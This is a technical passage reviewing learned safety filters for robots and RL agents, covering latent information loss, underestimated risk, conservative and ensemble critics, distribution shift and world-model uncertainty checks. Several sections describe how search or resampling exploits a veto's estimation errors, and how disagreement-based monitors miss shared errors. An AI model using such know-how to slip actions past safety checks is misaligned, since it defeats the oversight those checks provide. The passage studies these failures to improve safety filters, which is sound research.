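The same paper then compares encoders trained with and without an extra term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. By the median estimate, states with nearly the same latent could differ in their distance from the end of the track by about 1.6 metres without the term and about 6 centimetres with it. The average prediction error was slightly higher with the term, so a designer comparing encoders by this error would have had no reason to choose the better one.

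### The overlap and the false blocks it forces

Measuring the loss in metres requires the true state, which a deployed robot usually does not have. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian instead use a log of actions, each with its latent and a label for whether it turned out safe or dangerous. They group similar latents and actions into cells, because two logged actions almost never share exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one dangerous action.

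For the cart, take an invented log of 1,000 proposals, 20 of them dangerous, in four cells:

| Cell | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the edge | 600 | 0 |
| Near the edge, slow | 240 | 1 |
| Near the edge, medium speed | 110 | 4 |
| Near the edge, fast | 30 | 15 |

Each of the three cells near the edge contains a dangerous proposal. Together they hold 380 of the 980 safe proposals, so the overlap is 39%.

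Mootz and colleagues prove that if a filter makes one decision per cell and misses no dangerous action in the log, it must block at least the share of safe actions that fall in cells containing a dangerous action. The filter has to block each of those cells, which also blocks every safe action in them. Blocking only those cells reaches the minimum, so the bound is tight. It is the zero-miss end of the trade-off that the Neyman-Pearson lemma describes, calculated from recorded data.

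A single case can account for much of the overlap. If the cart's filter is permitted to miss the one dangerous slow proposal, which gives a miss rate of 5%, it can allow that whole cell, and its false-block rate drops from 39% to 14%. One wrong label can likewise add hundreds of safe actions to the overlap.

### Three places for the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stood in one of seven places. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and velocity. Each action consisted of five pushes, and the fallback was to brake. An action counted as dangerous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed.

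The study compared three designs that used the same planner. In the first, the world model was trained without safety labels, and a classifier then learned from the labels using the finished latent. In the second, the labels were also used to train the world model. The third left the world model unchanged and added a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Conformal calibration set each filter's threshold for a 2% miss rate, and the measured rates were all close to that.

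| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Block collisions missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

"Block collisions missed" is the miss rate for actions that were dangerous only because of the block. For the classifier on the planner's latent, this rate was more than seven times the overall target of 2%. The target is an average over all dangers, so most of the misses it allows can fall on the one kind of danger the latent omits.

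To check that the block was the cause, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block's position made the action dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent never separated a pair, blocking both scenes in 484 pairs and allowing both in 116. The filter with the separate encoder correctly separated 86% of the pairs using the same images, so the world model's encoder had discarded information that the images contained.

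Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. The other two filters had fewer collisions, 4% and 1%, but with them the planner neither reached the goal nor collided in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

Adding safe-or-dangerous labels to the world model's training changed little in the maze experiment, whereas the extra term in the pole experiment had a large effect. Differences in the encoders' inputs and training might explain this. The pole encoders received the true state and had to reproduce the cart's position, with a weight of ten on that term. The maze encoder received images and had to predict only the label, with a weight of one. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered, and the maze results with labels come from a single training run.

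### How far the overlap can be trusted

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% if one cell covers everything and the log contains a dangerous action, and zero if every logged action has its own cell. For the main results, each latent was divided into 100 cells. With 50 cells, the overlap was 97–100% on the planner's latent and 52–54% on the separate encoder's. With 200 cells, it was 84–86% on the planner's latent and 37% on the encoder's. The planner's latent had the higher overlap throughout, but a figure such as 45% is hard to interpret without knowing the cell size and the data used.

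The overlap is also not a lower limit on the share of safe actions blocked by the filters that ran. Their classifiers took the latent itself as input, so they could separate actions within a cell. Two latents are impossible for any classifier to separate only if they are identical. The classifiers were also calibrated to let some dangerous actions through. This is how the classifier on the planner's latent blocked only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96–97%.

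False blocks also depend on how well a classifier learns from its inputs. For comparison, Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on the full simulator state, which includes the block's position and leaves nothing out. It still blocked 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder's filter. The gap between the designs in the maze therefore probably reflects both missing information and the form in which the classifier receives the rest. At a higher permitted miss rate of 20%, all three designs blocked about 4% of safe actions, perhaps because that limit allowed the filters to miss most of the collisions they could not predict.

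### Adding a sensor, a memory or an encoder

A new sensor helps when it splits the cells that mix safe and dangerous actions. Suppose the cart gains a wetness sensor, and all five dangerous proposals in the slow and medium cells were on wet floors, along with 17 of the safe ones. A filter with no misses can then allow the dry-floor proposals in both cells. It must still block the 17 safe proposals on wet floors and the 30 fast ones, so the overlap falls from 39% to 4.8%.

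Earlier readings can sometimes make up for a missing sensor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), a safety critic that received a learned summary of past steps outperformed one without it on three simulated control tasks. Liu and colleagues give their insulin controller the last 24 minutes of readings and doses, because the risk at a given glucose level can depend on what came before. Performance changed little with somewhat shorter or longer windows, but they did not compare the controller with one that had no history.

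*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) compared two filters for a simulated car that met a person crossing the road. The person might be walking or riding a Segway, and their destination was unknown. The first filter updated its probabilities for these possibilities from the person's movements, while the second used only current positions and motion. The first filter's better information improved safety and reduced needless caution. Over 1,000 trials against a person trained to cause collisions, it kept the car safe in 94.3% of trials and completed the task in 99.8%, compared with 77.7% and 37.6% for the second.

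But the running estimate can be wrong. In a separate set of 20,000 trials, the filter's estimate ruled out what the person did in 475 cases, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely. About 0.5% of the remaining trials ended unsafely. The simulated person had also learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's probabilities close to even. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that memory can also go out of date, for example when an obstacle moves while it is out of view. In the two runs with the pole, no length of memory would have helped, because the cart's position never affected the latent.

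A separate safety encoder is the natural choice when the sensors record the danger but the planner's latent omits it. It leaves the planner unchanged but requires labelled outcomes and a second network at run time. Because the labels alone determine what it keeps, it may also discard signs of dangers missing from the labelled data.

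## Why learned risk estimates come out too low, and what raising them costs

An estimator with all the inputs it needs still makes errors, because it learns from limited data. Even if these errors average zero over all the available actions, a low score can reflect either low risk or an underestimate. The agent, the fallback and often the training procedure all favour low scores, so the actions they choose tend to be riskier than their scores indicate.

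### The lowest of several noisy scores

Suppose the cart has five possible actions, each with a true risk of 0.10. The estimator's error on each is +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability, independently of the others, so every score is right on average. But the lowest of the five scores is 0.05 unless all five errors are positive, which happens one time in 32. Its average is

(31/32) × 0.05 + (1/32) × 0.15 ≈ 0.053

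or little more than half the true risk. With two actions, the average would be 0.075. The effect weakens when the true risks differ by much more than the errors, because the lowest score then usually belongs to the safest action.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies this bias as a key cause of violations during training under a cost limit. Some critics take the minimum explicitly, as FAITH's recursion does when it uses the lowest score over the next actions. SQRL's critic instead averages over the agent's next actions, but this can have a similar effect. If training pushes the agent towards low-scoring actions, its next actions will tend to be ones whose risk the critic underestimates. Gao and colleagues make this argument for actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and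 another scores them.

### How bootstrapping passes the bias back

With bootstrapping, a low score for one state lowers the training target for the state before it. Suppose each update adds an underestimate of b, in every state. The total underestimate B then satisfies

B = b + γB, so B = b / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so an underestimate of 0.001 per update grows to 0.1. An action that should score 0.19 would then score 0.09, which is below the cart's threshold of 0.10, so it would not be vetoed.

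This is a worst case, because it requires errors in the same direction at every state the agent might reach. If the episode ends within ten steps, the factor is at most 9.6. Risk scores also can't usefully fall below zero, so an action with a true risk of 0.02 can't be underestimated by much. The bias can be largest for actions with substantial risk, which are the ones a veto is meant to block.

A lower discount factor γ limits how much the error accumulates. Recovery RL's γ of 0.65 multiplies the error by only 2.9. But a low γ also directly lowers the scores of distant failures, which introduces a different kind of underestimate.

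### The bias in trained critics

Two groups have compared trained cost critics' predictions with the costs that agents incurred. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied SAC-Lag, which subtracts a weighted predicted cost from reward, raising the weight while the predicted cost is over the limit and lowering it while it is under. During training, they compared the critic's prediction with the current policy's average discounted cost over 100 episodes. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often exceeded its limit.

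SAC-Lag reuses data from earlier policies, which adds its own errors. But Gao and colleagues, averaging over 1,000 episodes, found consistent underestimation in CPO and PID Lagrangian, two methods that train on fresh data from the current policy. In all three methods, the critic influences how the policy learns but does not veto individual actions. The measurements therefore show the direction of the bias, but not how many misses it would cause in a veto.

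Wu and colleagues also explain why the bias matters more for cost than for reward. An agent can improve its reward as long as the estimates rank the actions correctly, but cost must be compared with a fixed limit. If the true cost is above the limit and the estimate is below it, the weight on cost falls when it should rise. A veto also depends on the absolute size of its scores.

A common remedy is to train two critics and use the higher score, as Recovery RL does. In the five-action example, two critics with independent errors raise the average lowest score from 0.053 to 0.074, and three raise it to 0.101, nearly removing the bias. But this also raises the scores of actions whose risk was not underestimated. An action with a true risk of 0.06 would score 0.11 and fail the threshold half the time with one critic, and seven times in eight with three.

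Adding critics changes nothing if they all make identical errors. Gao and colleagues tested the two-critic remedy on two navigation tasks and found that it reduced but did not eliminate the underestimation. They attribute the remainder to correlation between the two networks.

### An agent that searches for misses

Even with no bias in training, repeated proposals can defeat a veto. Suppose the cart reaches a spot where every movement is dangerous, and the emergency stop would be safe there but runs only if no proposal passes. The veto misses each dangerous proposal with probability β = 5%, independently. With one proposal, a dangerous action runs 5% of the time. If the agent can resample up to 100 times, the probability that at least one dangerous action passes is

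1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Correlated errors lower this probability. If a single error, such as misjudging the distance to the edge, affects the estimates for every movement at that spot, either all 100 proposals pass or none do, and the probability stays at 5%. If the proposals fall into ten groups, with one shared error per group, it is 40%. Correlation makes a second estimator less useful, but it also gives resampling fewer separate chances to find a miss.

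Resampling is also risky when a few safe actions exist. Suppose 90% of the agent's proposals are dangerous, and the veto stops 95% of the dangerous ones (β = 5%) and 10% of the safe ones (α = 10%). Of every 1,000 proposals, 45 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones pass, so an agent that resamples until something passes runs a dangerous action one time in three.

### Accuracy on held-out data and on the planner's proposals

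In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how search exploits a learned score. Their scorers predict reward, not risk, from comparisons between pairs of recorded movements, but the selection works the same way. At each step, the planner draws 256 variations on the plan of a policy that imitates demonstrations, scores them all, and executes the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search weights the plans fairly evenly, while hard search gives almost all the weight to the top-scoring ones.

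In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. A scorer trained on 500 comparisons picked the better movement in 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. The imitation policy on its own opened the drawer in all ten runs, with an average return of 898. Gentle search with the learned scorer lowered the average return to 707, and hard search lowered it to 504 and left the drawer shut in 9 of 20 runs. Hard search with the true reward raised the average return to 1,090, so the losses came from errors in the learned scorer.

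Scorers trained on a person's judgements gave a more extreme result. With 300 comparisons, held-out accuracy was 97%, but hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The person could not choose between the movements in 55 of the pairs. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, but when they kept only the pairs the person could decide, it never opened. The planner depended on the order of nearly equal plans, which accuracy on clear-cut pairs does not measure. A veto tested only on clearly dangerous and clearly safe actions could likewise misrank actions near its threshold.

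A scorer's low accuracy on recorded data did not reliably predict poor performance in use either. For a hopping robot, a scorer's estimates correlated with the true reward at 0.08 on labelled data but at 0.66 on the planner's proposals. In a window-opening task, search with a learned scorer improved the return throughout.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how misleading the chosen score can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across N proposals. If the planner picks the single best-scoring one, its improvement over the average proposal can fall short of the predicted improvement by at most

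σ √(N − 1)

The proof uses no property specific to rewards, so the limit also applies to risk scores. With the cart's five actions and σ = 0.05, the limit is 0.10. The estimator reaches it by underrating the chosen action by 0.10 and overrating each of the other four by 0.025. With 256 proposals, the limit is about 16σ, although random errors would rarely come close.

Comparisons from the planner's own runs helped more than most changes to the search. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from those runs, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. SQRL uses fresh episodes for a similar reason. A veto selects less strongly for its estimator's errors than this planner does, because a proposal only has to pass the threshold, not get the best score. The selection is stronger when most proposals fail, or when the fallback picks the lowest score.

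### Raising the scores on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter underestimation by training the critic to overestimate. Their method, CSC, adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = ½ E[(Q(s,a) − target)²] + w (E_data[Q(s,a)] − E_policy[Q(s,a)])

The first term pulls each score towards its bootstrapped target. The second, weighted by w, lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data and raises those of actions the current policy would choose. This is meant to make the scores pessimistic for actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data.

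If the critic could set every score separately, the minimum of this loss would be at

Q(s,a) = target + w (p/d − 1)

where p is the policy's probability of choosing the action and d is the action's share of the recorded data in that state. Suppose dashing makes up 20% of the cart's records near the stairs, but the policy now dashes 40% of the time. With w = 0.1, the score for dashing rises by 0.10. Turning away has gone from 80% to 60%, so its score falls by 0.025. Averaged over the policy's choices, the scores rise by 0.025. If the policy matches the records, nothing changes.

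The overestimate therefore holds on average over the policy's actions, but individual scores can still be too low, which matters because each veto depends on a single score.

CSC's veto threshold is (1 − γ) times the permitted failure rate minus the failure rate in the previous round of training, with the subtraction done first. With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 0.03 and no failures in the previous round, the threshold is 0.0003. If the previous round's rate exceeds the permitted one, the threshold is negative and no probability can fall below it. In practice, the system draws up to 100 actions and runs the one with the lowest score, even if none passes. It therefore relies heavily on choosing the lowest of many noisy scores, which is the same operation that produced the underestimate in the five-action example.

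### The failure bound, term by term

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each updated policy. It holds with high probability and has the form

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γA/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, measured by the KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. A is the largest average change in predicted risk, in any state, from switching to the new policy for one step. The published settings are γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01.

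| Term | Meaning | Size at those settings |
|---|---|---|
| χ | The permitted failure probability | Chosen by the designer, for example 0.03 |
| ζ | Error in measuring the old policy's failure rate | Shrinks with more data |
| −Δ/(1 − γ) | Credit for the critic's average overestimate, Δ | −100Δ |
| √(2δ) γA/(1 − γ)² | Allowance for the change of policy | About 1,400A |

The proof assumes that Δ is positive. If the critic underestimates risk by 0.001 on average, Δ is −0.001 and its term adds 0.1 to the bound. A permitted rate of 0.03 then becomes 0.13, before the allowance for the change of policy.

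That allowance is a larger problem because it exceeds 1, the highest possible probability, once A exceeds about 0.0007. To keep the allowance below 0.01, A would have to be below about 0.000007 in every state. The paper's only general limit on A is 2, which makes the allowance about 2,800. To cancel that, the critic would have to overestimate by more than 28 on average, but CSC caps its scores at 1. At the published settings, the theorem does not by itself guarantee a failure probability below 1.

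The bound also assumes that every executed action passed the veto, but the implementation runs the lowest-scoring action when none passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, and they observed failures even with the permitted rate set to zero. CSC reduced failures in simulation compared with earlier methods, but it performed nearly the same with the weight w at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so the size of the deliberate overestimate may not be what made the system safer.

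### Using disagreement as a margin

Wu and colleagues add a margin that depends on how uncertain the critic appears to be. They train four to six cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights, and use

score = mean + k × standard deviation

across the critics. This is called an upper confidence bound. The margin is large where the critics disagree and shrinks as they converge, so in principle it adds caution only where data are scarce. The method also stabilises the policy during training, so that new data accumulate around one solution and the disagreement there falls.

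In their tests, a larger k generally lowered cost, but too large a k also limited reward. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and on two tasks the agent never settled within its limit. However, early in training on one navigation task, the bound was still below the true cost, which they attribute to the task rarely producing any cost.

Disagreement among the critics reveals only the errors they don't share. One proposal is dangerous mainly on wet floors, but the cart cannot sense whether a floor is wet, so every critic learns the same average score for it, about 0.04. With enough data, the standard deviation of the critics' scores approaches zero, and no reasonable k raises the score to 0.10. Bakshi and Bose measured a similar effect in their reward scorers, where the spread of the actual errors was up to 2.8 times what the disagreement indicated.

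In their drawer task, this kind of caution helped much more with synthetic comparisons than with human ones. With 500 synthetic comparisons, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean score raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801. With the human comparisons, it raised the return only from 216 to 261, and the drawer opened in one run out of ten. These results suggest that the scorers disagreed about the states that search reached with the synthetic comparisons, but shared their mistakes with the human ones.

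### Where to add the caution

Adding the same amount to every score has the same effect on a veto as lowering its threshold, so it only trades misses for false blocks. To improve that trade-off, the increase must be larger for the actions whose risk the estimator understates.

Raising all risk estimates uniformly can also interfere with learning. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics blur the boundary between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions. The policy learns from the slope of the critic's scores, which should point toward lower risk. If the critic gives nearly every action a high risk score, the slope becomes flat or misleading, and the policy stops improving. Some overestimates also persist because the agent never retries the actions they block.

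Gao and colleagues direct the caution towards known dangers. Their method, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost, and adds an artificial cost when the current state resembles them. Before normalisation, this extra cost is

√( sum over the 10 nearest stored states of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) )

with distances measured on a compressed version of the state. If all ten stored states match the current one, the sum is 10 and the extra cost is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each, it is about 0.95. A weight on the extra cost rises when the critic underestimates the observed cost and falls when it overestimates.

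With this correction, the gap between predicted and actual cost approached zero, and MICE had fewer violations than the methods it modified. Replacing the extra cost with a constant worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This supports choosing carefully where to raise the estimates. But the memory contains only dangers the agent has already met. The weight also includes a factor of γⁿ after n updates, which at γ = 0.99 falls below 1% after about 460 updates. An underestimate that persists late in training therefore receives little correction. The proof that the critic converges relies on this fading.

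Bethell and colleagues direct the caution towards unfamiliar and costly actions instead. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) estimates how strongly each training example could still change the critic:

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + cI)⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to its parameters, the sum covers the examples in the current training batch, and cI is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. If many examples in the batch affect the parameters in the same way, u is small. The conservative term is weighted by log(1 + u), and the weight doubles when the predicted cost is above the batch average.

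A second step takes the most uncertain examples and moves their scores towards a weighted average of the costs of nearby, less uncertain examples. This can reduce false blocks, but it assumes cost changes smoothly. If all the nearby examples stopped just short of the stair edge, an untried action that crosses it could receive a low score.

To test the critics, Bethell and colleagues compared predicted cost maps with the true one in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. Lower is better in every column:

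| Critic | Error in the slope | Error in separating safe from hazardous areas | Error in how concentrated the hazards are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety critic | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.50 |
| CSC | 1.95 | 0.04 | 3.02 |
| USC | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.16 |

USC's slope error was 83% lower than the plain critic's and 95% lower than CSC's, which supports the claim that conservative training can give a policy poor directions. CSC had the lowest error in separating safe areas from hazardous ones, but its uncertainty range overlapped with USC's. A veto compares scores with a threshold and does not use their slope, so the best critic for training a policy may not be the best for blocking its actions.

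The cost results are less clear. The paper reports a reduction in violations of about 40%, but this compares USC with an agent that has no safety mechanism, on a task called CarButton1. During training there, USC's average cost was 6.02 per episode, against 9.50 for the unprotected agent and 5.57 for CSC. Ten test runs after training gave these average costs, with the share of runs that completed the task in brackets:

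| Task | Cost limit | Plain safety critic | CSC | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 4.8 (100%) | 2.0 (100%) | 0.7 (100%) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 31.2 (100%) | 27.0 (100%) | 20.3 (100%) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 0.0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 0.0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |

USC completed every run but exceeded the cost limit on three of these four tasks. On CarButton1, its cost was twice CSC's, but costs varied so much that ten runs are too few to rank the two methods reliably. The plain critic's agent incurred no cost on CarButton2 because it never completed the task and earned almost no reward, so a low cost alone does not show that a critic estimates risk well.

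## Errors in states and actions the training data did not cover

Extra caution helps most where the estimator is wrong, and some of its largest errors occur in out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the data used to train or calibrate it.

An estimator used for vetoes can face states, actions or dynamics that its training data did not cover. A cart whose records cover only straight landings may reach a curved one. On a familiar landing, it may propose a hard reverse one metre from the edge, though its records contain only turns at that distance. Or the floor may have been polished, so that a familiar action in a familiar place carries the cart further than before. A new state or action changes the estimator's inputs, which gives a monitor something to detect, but changed dynamics can leave the inputs exactly as they were. The estimator returns a score in every case, and nothing measured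 on the old data limits how wrong that score can be.

### How a new policy shifts the data

The world doesn't have to change for this to happen. Suppose the error in the cart's predicted position stays within its margin on 98% of steps in the middle of the landing, but on only 20% of steps near the edge. The policy that collected the data spent 4% of its steps near the edge, so the margin's coverage was

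0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.20 ≈ 0.95

A later policy finds that the route along the edge is quicker and spends 60% of its steps there. Coverage falls to

0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.20 ≈ 0.51

although the landing, the estimator and the margin are all the same as before.

Reinforcement learning shifts the states and actions away from those in the training data because it keeps changing the policy to increase reward. The veto adds to this shift by executing corrected actions that the policy used to collect the data might never have chosen. Kushwaha and Biron point out that the shift undermines conformal calibration of the margin, which assumes that new cases are comparable to the held-out ones.

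### A 95% margin on newly trained policies

Kushwaha and Biron measured the effect on simulated robots. They collected data with one trained policy, adding slight random noise to its actions, and fitted their nearly linear model to part of the data. They then set the margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on the rest. In new episodes run with the policy that had collected the data, the margin covered 94–96% of errors. For policies later trained with reinforcement learning, median coverage fell to 31% on a 3D quadrotor following a path, and coverage was 3% for one policy on a hovering 2D quadrotor.

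Most of this loss came from new actions. Coverage was lower for policies whose actions differed more from those of the policy that collected the data, compared in the same states. The rank correlation between coverage and this difference was −0.90 for hovering in 2D and −0.80 in 3D.

The cause was too little independent variation in the recorded actions. Suppose the cart's speed v responds to a motor command u as

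next v = v + 0.5u

and the collecting policy always brakes in proportion to speed, with u = −0.4v. Every record then shows the next speed as 0.8v. But the model

next v = 0.6v − 0.5u

fits those records perfectly too, with the wrong sign for the motor. At 1 m/s, a command of −1 really slows the cart to 0.5 m/s, while this model predicts that it will speed up to 1.1 m/s. A filter that relied on the model would press the accelerator in order to slow down. Held-out data from the same policy would not reveal the fault, because the model fits them just as well.

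Random noise in the actions makes them partly independent of the state, but the quadrotor data contained very little of it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the actions overall, so only about 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. In the fitted model of the 3D quadrotor, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, and the last estimate had the wrong sign. Coverage was still close to 95% near the actions of the policy that collected the data.

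### More varied actions, a wider margin or new data

Kushwaha and Biron then tried three remedies on the hovering tasks, scoring each on the same recorded episodes with the filter switched off.

More varied actions worked best overall. Raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 shrank the errors in the motors' effects to −0.1% in 2D and to between −25% and +12% in 3D. Coverage rose from 0.17–0.52 to 0.83–0.98 for the 3D policies furthest from the collecting policy, and from almost zero to between 0.18 and 0.96 for the furthest 2D policies. The remaining low values came from extreme policies that pushed the motors to their limits.

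Recalibration alone meant keeping the faulty model and recomputing the margin on the new policy's episodes. This restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. For the altitude limits, the ratio of the largest correction the motors could make in one step to the margin fell to 0.71 and 1.9. At 0.71, the margin requires a larger correction than the motors can make in one step. A wide enough margin can cover a wrong model's errors, but it may leave the filter with no action that satisfies it.

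Fitting a new model to data from the new policy gave a coverage of 0.96. But this requires running the policy first to collect the data, and further training changes the policy again.

Kushwaha and Biron adopted the noisier data for all their models. They also fixed a fault that the noise had exposed. In one diverging episode, the quadrotor's heading passed from +180° to −180°, and this apparent jump of almost a full turn distorted the entire fit. Coverage on trained policies changed as follows, with the lowest policy in brackets:

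| Task | Coverage with little action noise | Coverage after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 2D, hovering | 0.72 (0.03) | 0.96 (0.18) |
| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 0.54 (0.18) | 0.88 (0.39) |
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.96 (0.85) |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 0.31 (0.15) | 0.93 (0.78) |
| Walker (two-legged) | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.64 (0.29) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.18 (0.00) | 0.53 (0.02) |

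In an earlier version of the study, Kushwaha and Biron reported that the size of the margin predicted how well a filter would work. They withdrew that claim because coverage at one fixed margin ranged from 0.003 to 0.95, depending on the policy.

### Adapting the margin during training

The two running robots stayed far below the target, probably because the model describes contact with the ground poorly. For these tasks, Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin ρ after every training step:

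ρ ← ρ + c (0.95 − covered)

where "covered" is 1 if the latest error was within the margin and 0 if not, and c is a small constant. Each error outside the margin widens it by 0.95c, and each error inside narrows it by 0.05c. The two effects balance when 95% of errors are inside.

With this rule, the trained agents broke the speed limit on 2.4% of Walker steps and 0.0% of HalfCheetah steps. With the margin fixed at its calibrated value, the figures were 31.9% and 72.3%. The fixed-margin agents earned about a fifth more reward.

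The rule recalibrates the filter's margin without making the model more accurate, so the filter compensates for the model's errors with a more conservative margin. It controls average coverage over a long run, but not coverage in any single episode. The margin also has to stop changing at some point, and after that it won't adjust if the policy or the robot changes again.

### When the dynamics change

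Accuracy on the old dynamics can offer little protection once the dynamics change. When Kushwaha and Biron made a quadrotor 5% heavier, their filtered agent broke a protected limit in every 3D episode, whereas it broke none without the extra weight. The motors could produce at most 10% more thrust than hovering requires, so the extra weight used up half of that reserve.

Replacing the learned model with the simulator's own equations for the original quadrotor cut the one-step error by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the heavier quadrotor still broke the altitude floor in every 3D episode. For a quadrotor that was 5% lighter, the better model reduced the share of unsafe episodes in 3D hovering from 26% to 4%.

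Larger margins helped in the heavier case. When Kushwaha and Biron chose the margins by testing on a mixture that included the changed weights, the selected 3D margins were two to eight times as large, and between 0% and 16% of the heavier episodes remained unsafe. Choosing margins this way requires someone to anticipate the change in weight.

### How a wrong imagined future hides a danger

Some filters never learn from real failures at run time. They judge futures that a world model predicts, which researchers call imagined futures. The estimator learns a safety value V for each latent z, using FAITH's recursion with the signs reversed, so that low values mean danger:

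V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z') }

Here l(z) is negative when a classifier labels the latent z as a failure, and z' is the next latent the world model predicts. If that prediction is wrong, the error carries over into V.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The world model's training data contained no case of the car entering one of them. When the researchers used the model to predict the result of driving into that region, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place on the next step. A value function trained on this prediction learns to rate the route as safe. The error also affects the fallback, because the maximum in the recursion favours actions whose predicted outcomes are too good.

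A monitor that checks only whether the predicted state resembles states in the training data will miss this error, because the place the car jumped to does resemble them. The monitor has to check whether the training data supports the predicted transition.

### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues built such a check into a filter called UNISafe. They train five or ten additional networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the disagreement score is

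u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict that the cart will stop 0.5 metres from the edge, give or take 0.2, the score is zero, because they agree on how uncertain the outcome is. If they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, each with great confidence, the score is high.

The researchers set the threshold with conformal calibration on held-out trajectories. This limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar ones it catches, since the calibration data contains no unfamiliar examples. They then treat any transition above the threshold as a failure in itself and learn V and the fallback with this wider definition. The filter can therefore steer the robot away several steps before it would reach an unfamiliar transition.

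In one test, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. UNISafe accepted 5% of unsafe states and rejected 7% of safe ones. A version that used only the familiarity of the predicted latent accepted 44% of unsafe states. Raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states it accepted from 5% to 57%.

Seo and colleagues also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

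| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps changed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe (same method, no disagreement check) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| COMBO (conservative training, no disagreement check) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe with the networks' overall variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

COMBO changed more than half of the steps and prevented no failures overall, so frequent intervention is not evidence of safety. The variance version does not distinguish random outcomes from unfamiliar ones. It had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but ran out of time more than three times as often.

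For a hardware test, the researchers trained UNISafe on 720 attempts by a robot arm to play Jenga, 90 of which failed. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of these sequences toppled it again with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement among networks measures how firmly the training data determine a prediction, so it cannot show that the environment no longer behaves as it did in those data. *When World Models Lie* demonstrates this with a simulated car and a slippery zone that multiplies its speed by 1.5. The 1,500 training trajectories came from the same environment without the zone. When the car entered the zone, UNISafe's networks all predicted the speed it would have had without it. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the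 car hit an obstacle.

ACoFi, another filter in the test, compares the critic with its own training target, and it did no better. It becomes more cautious when the critic's value for an action exceeds the bootstrapped target. That gap was zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the critic and the target had both learned from the same wrong model.

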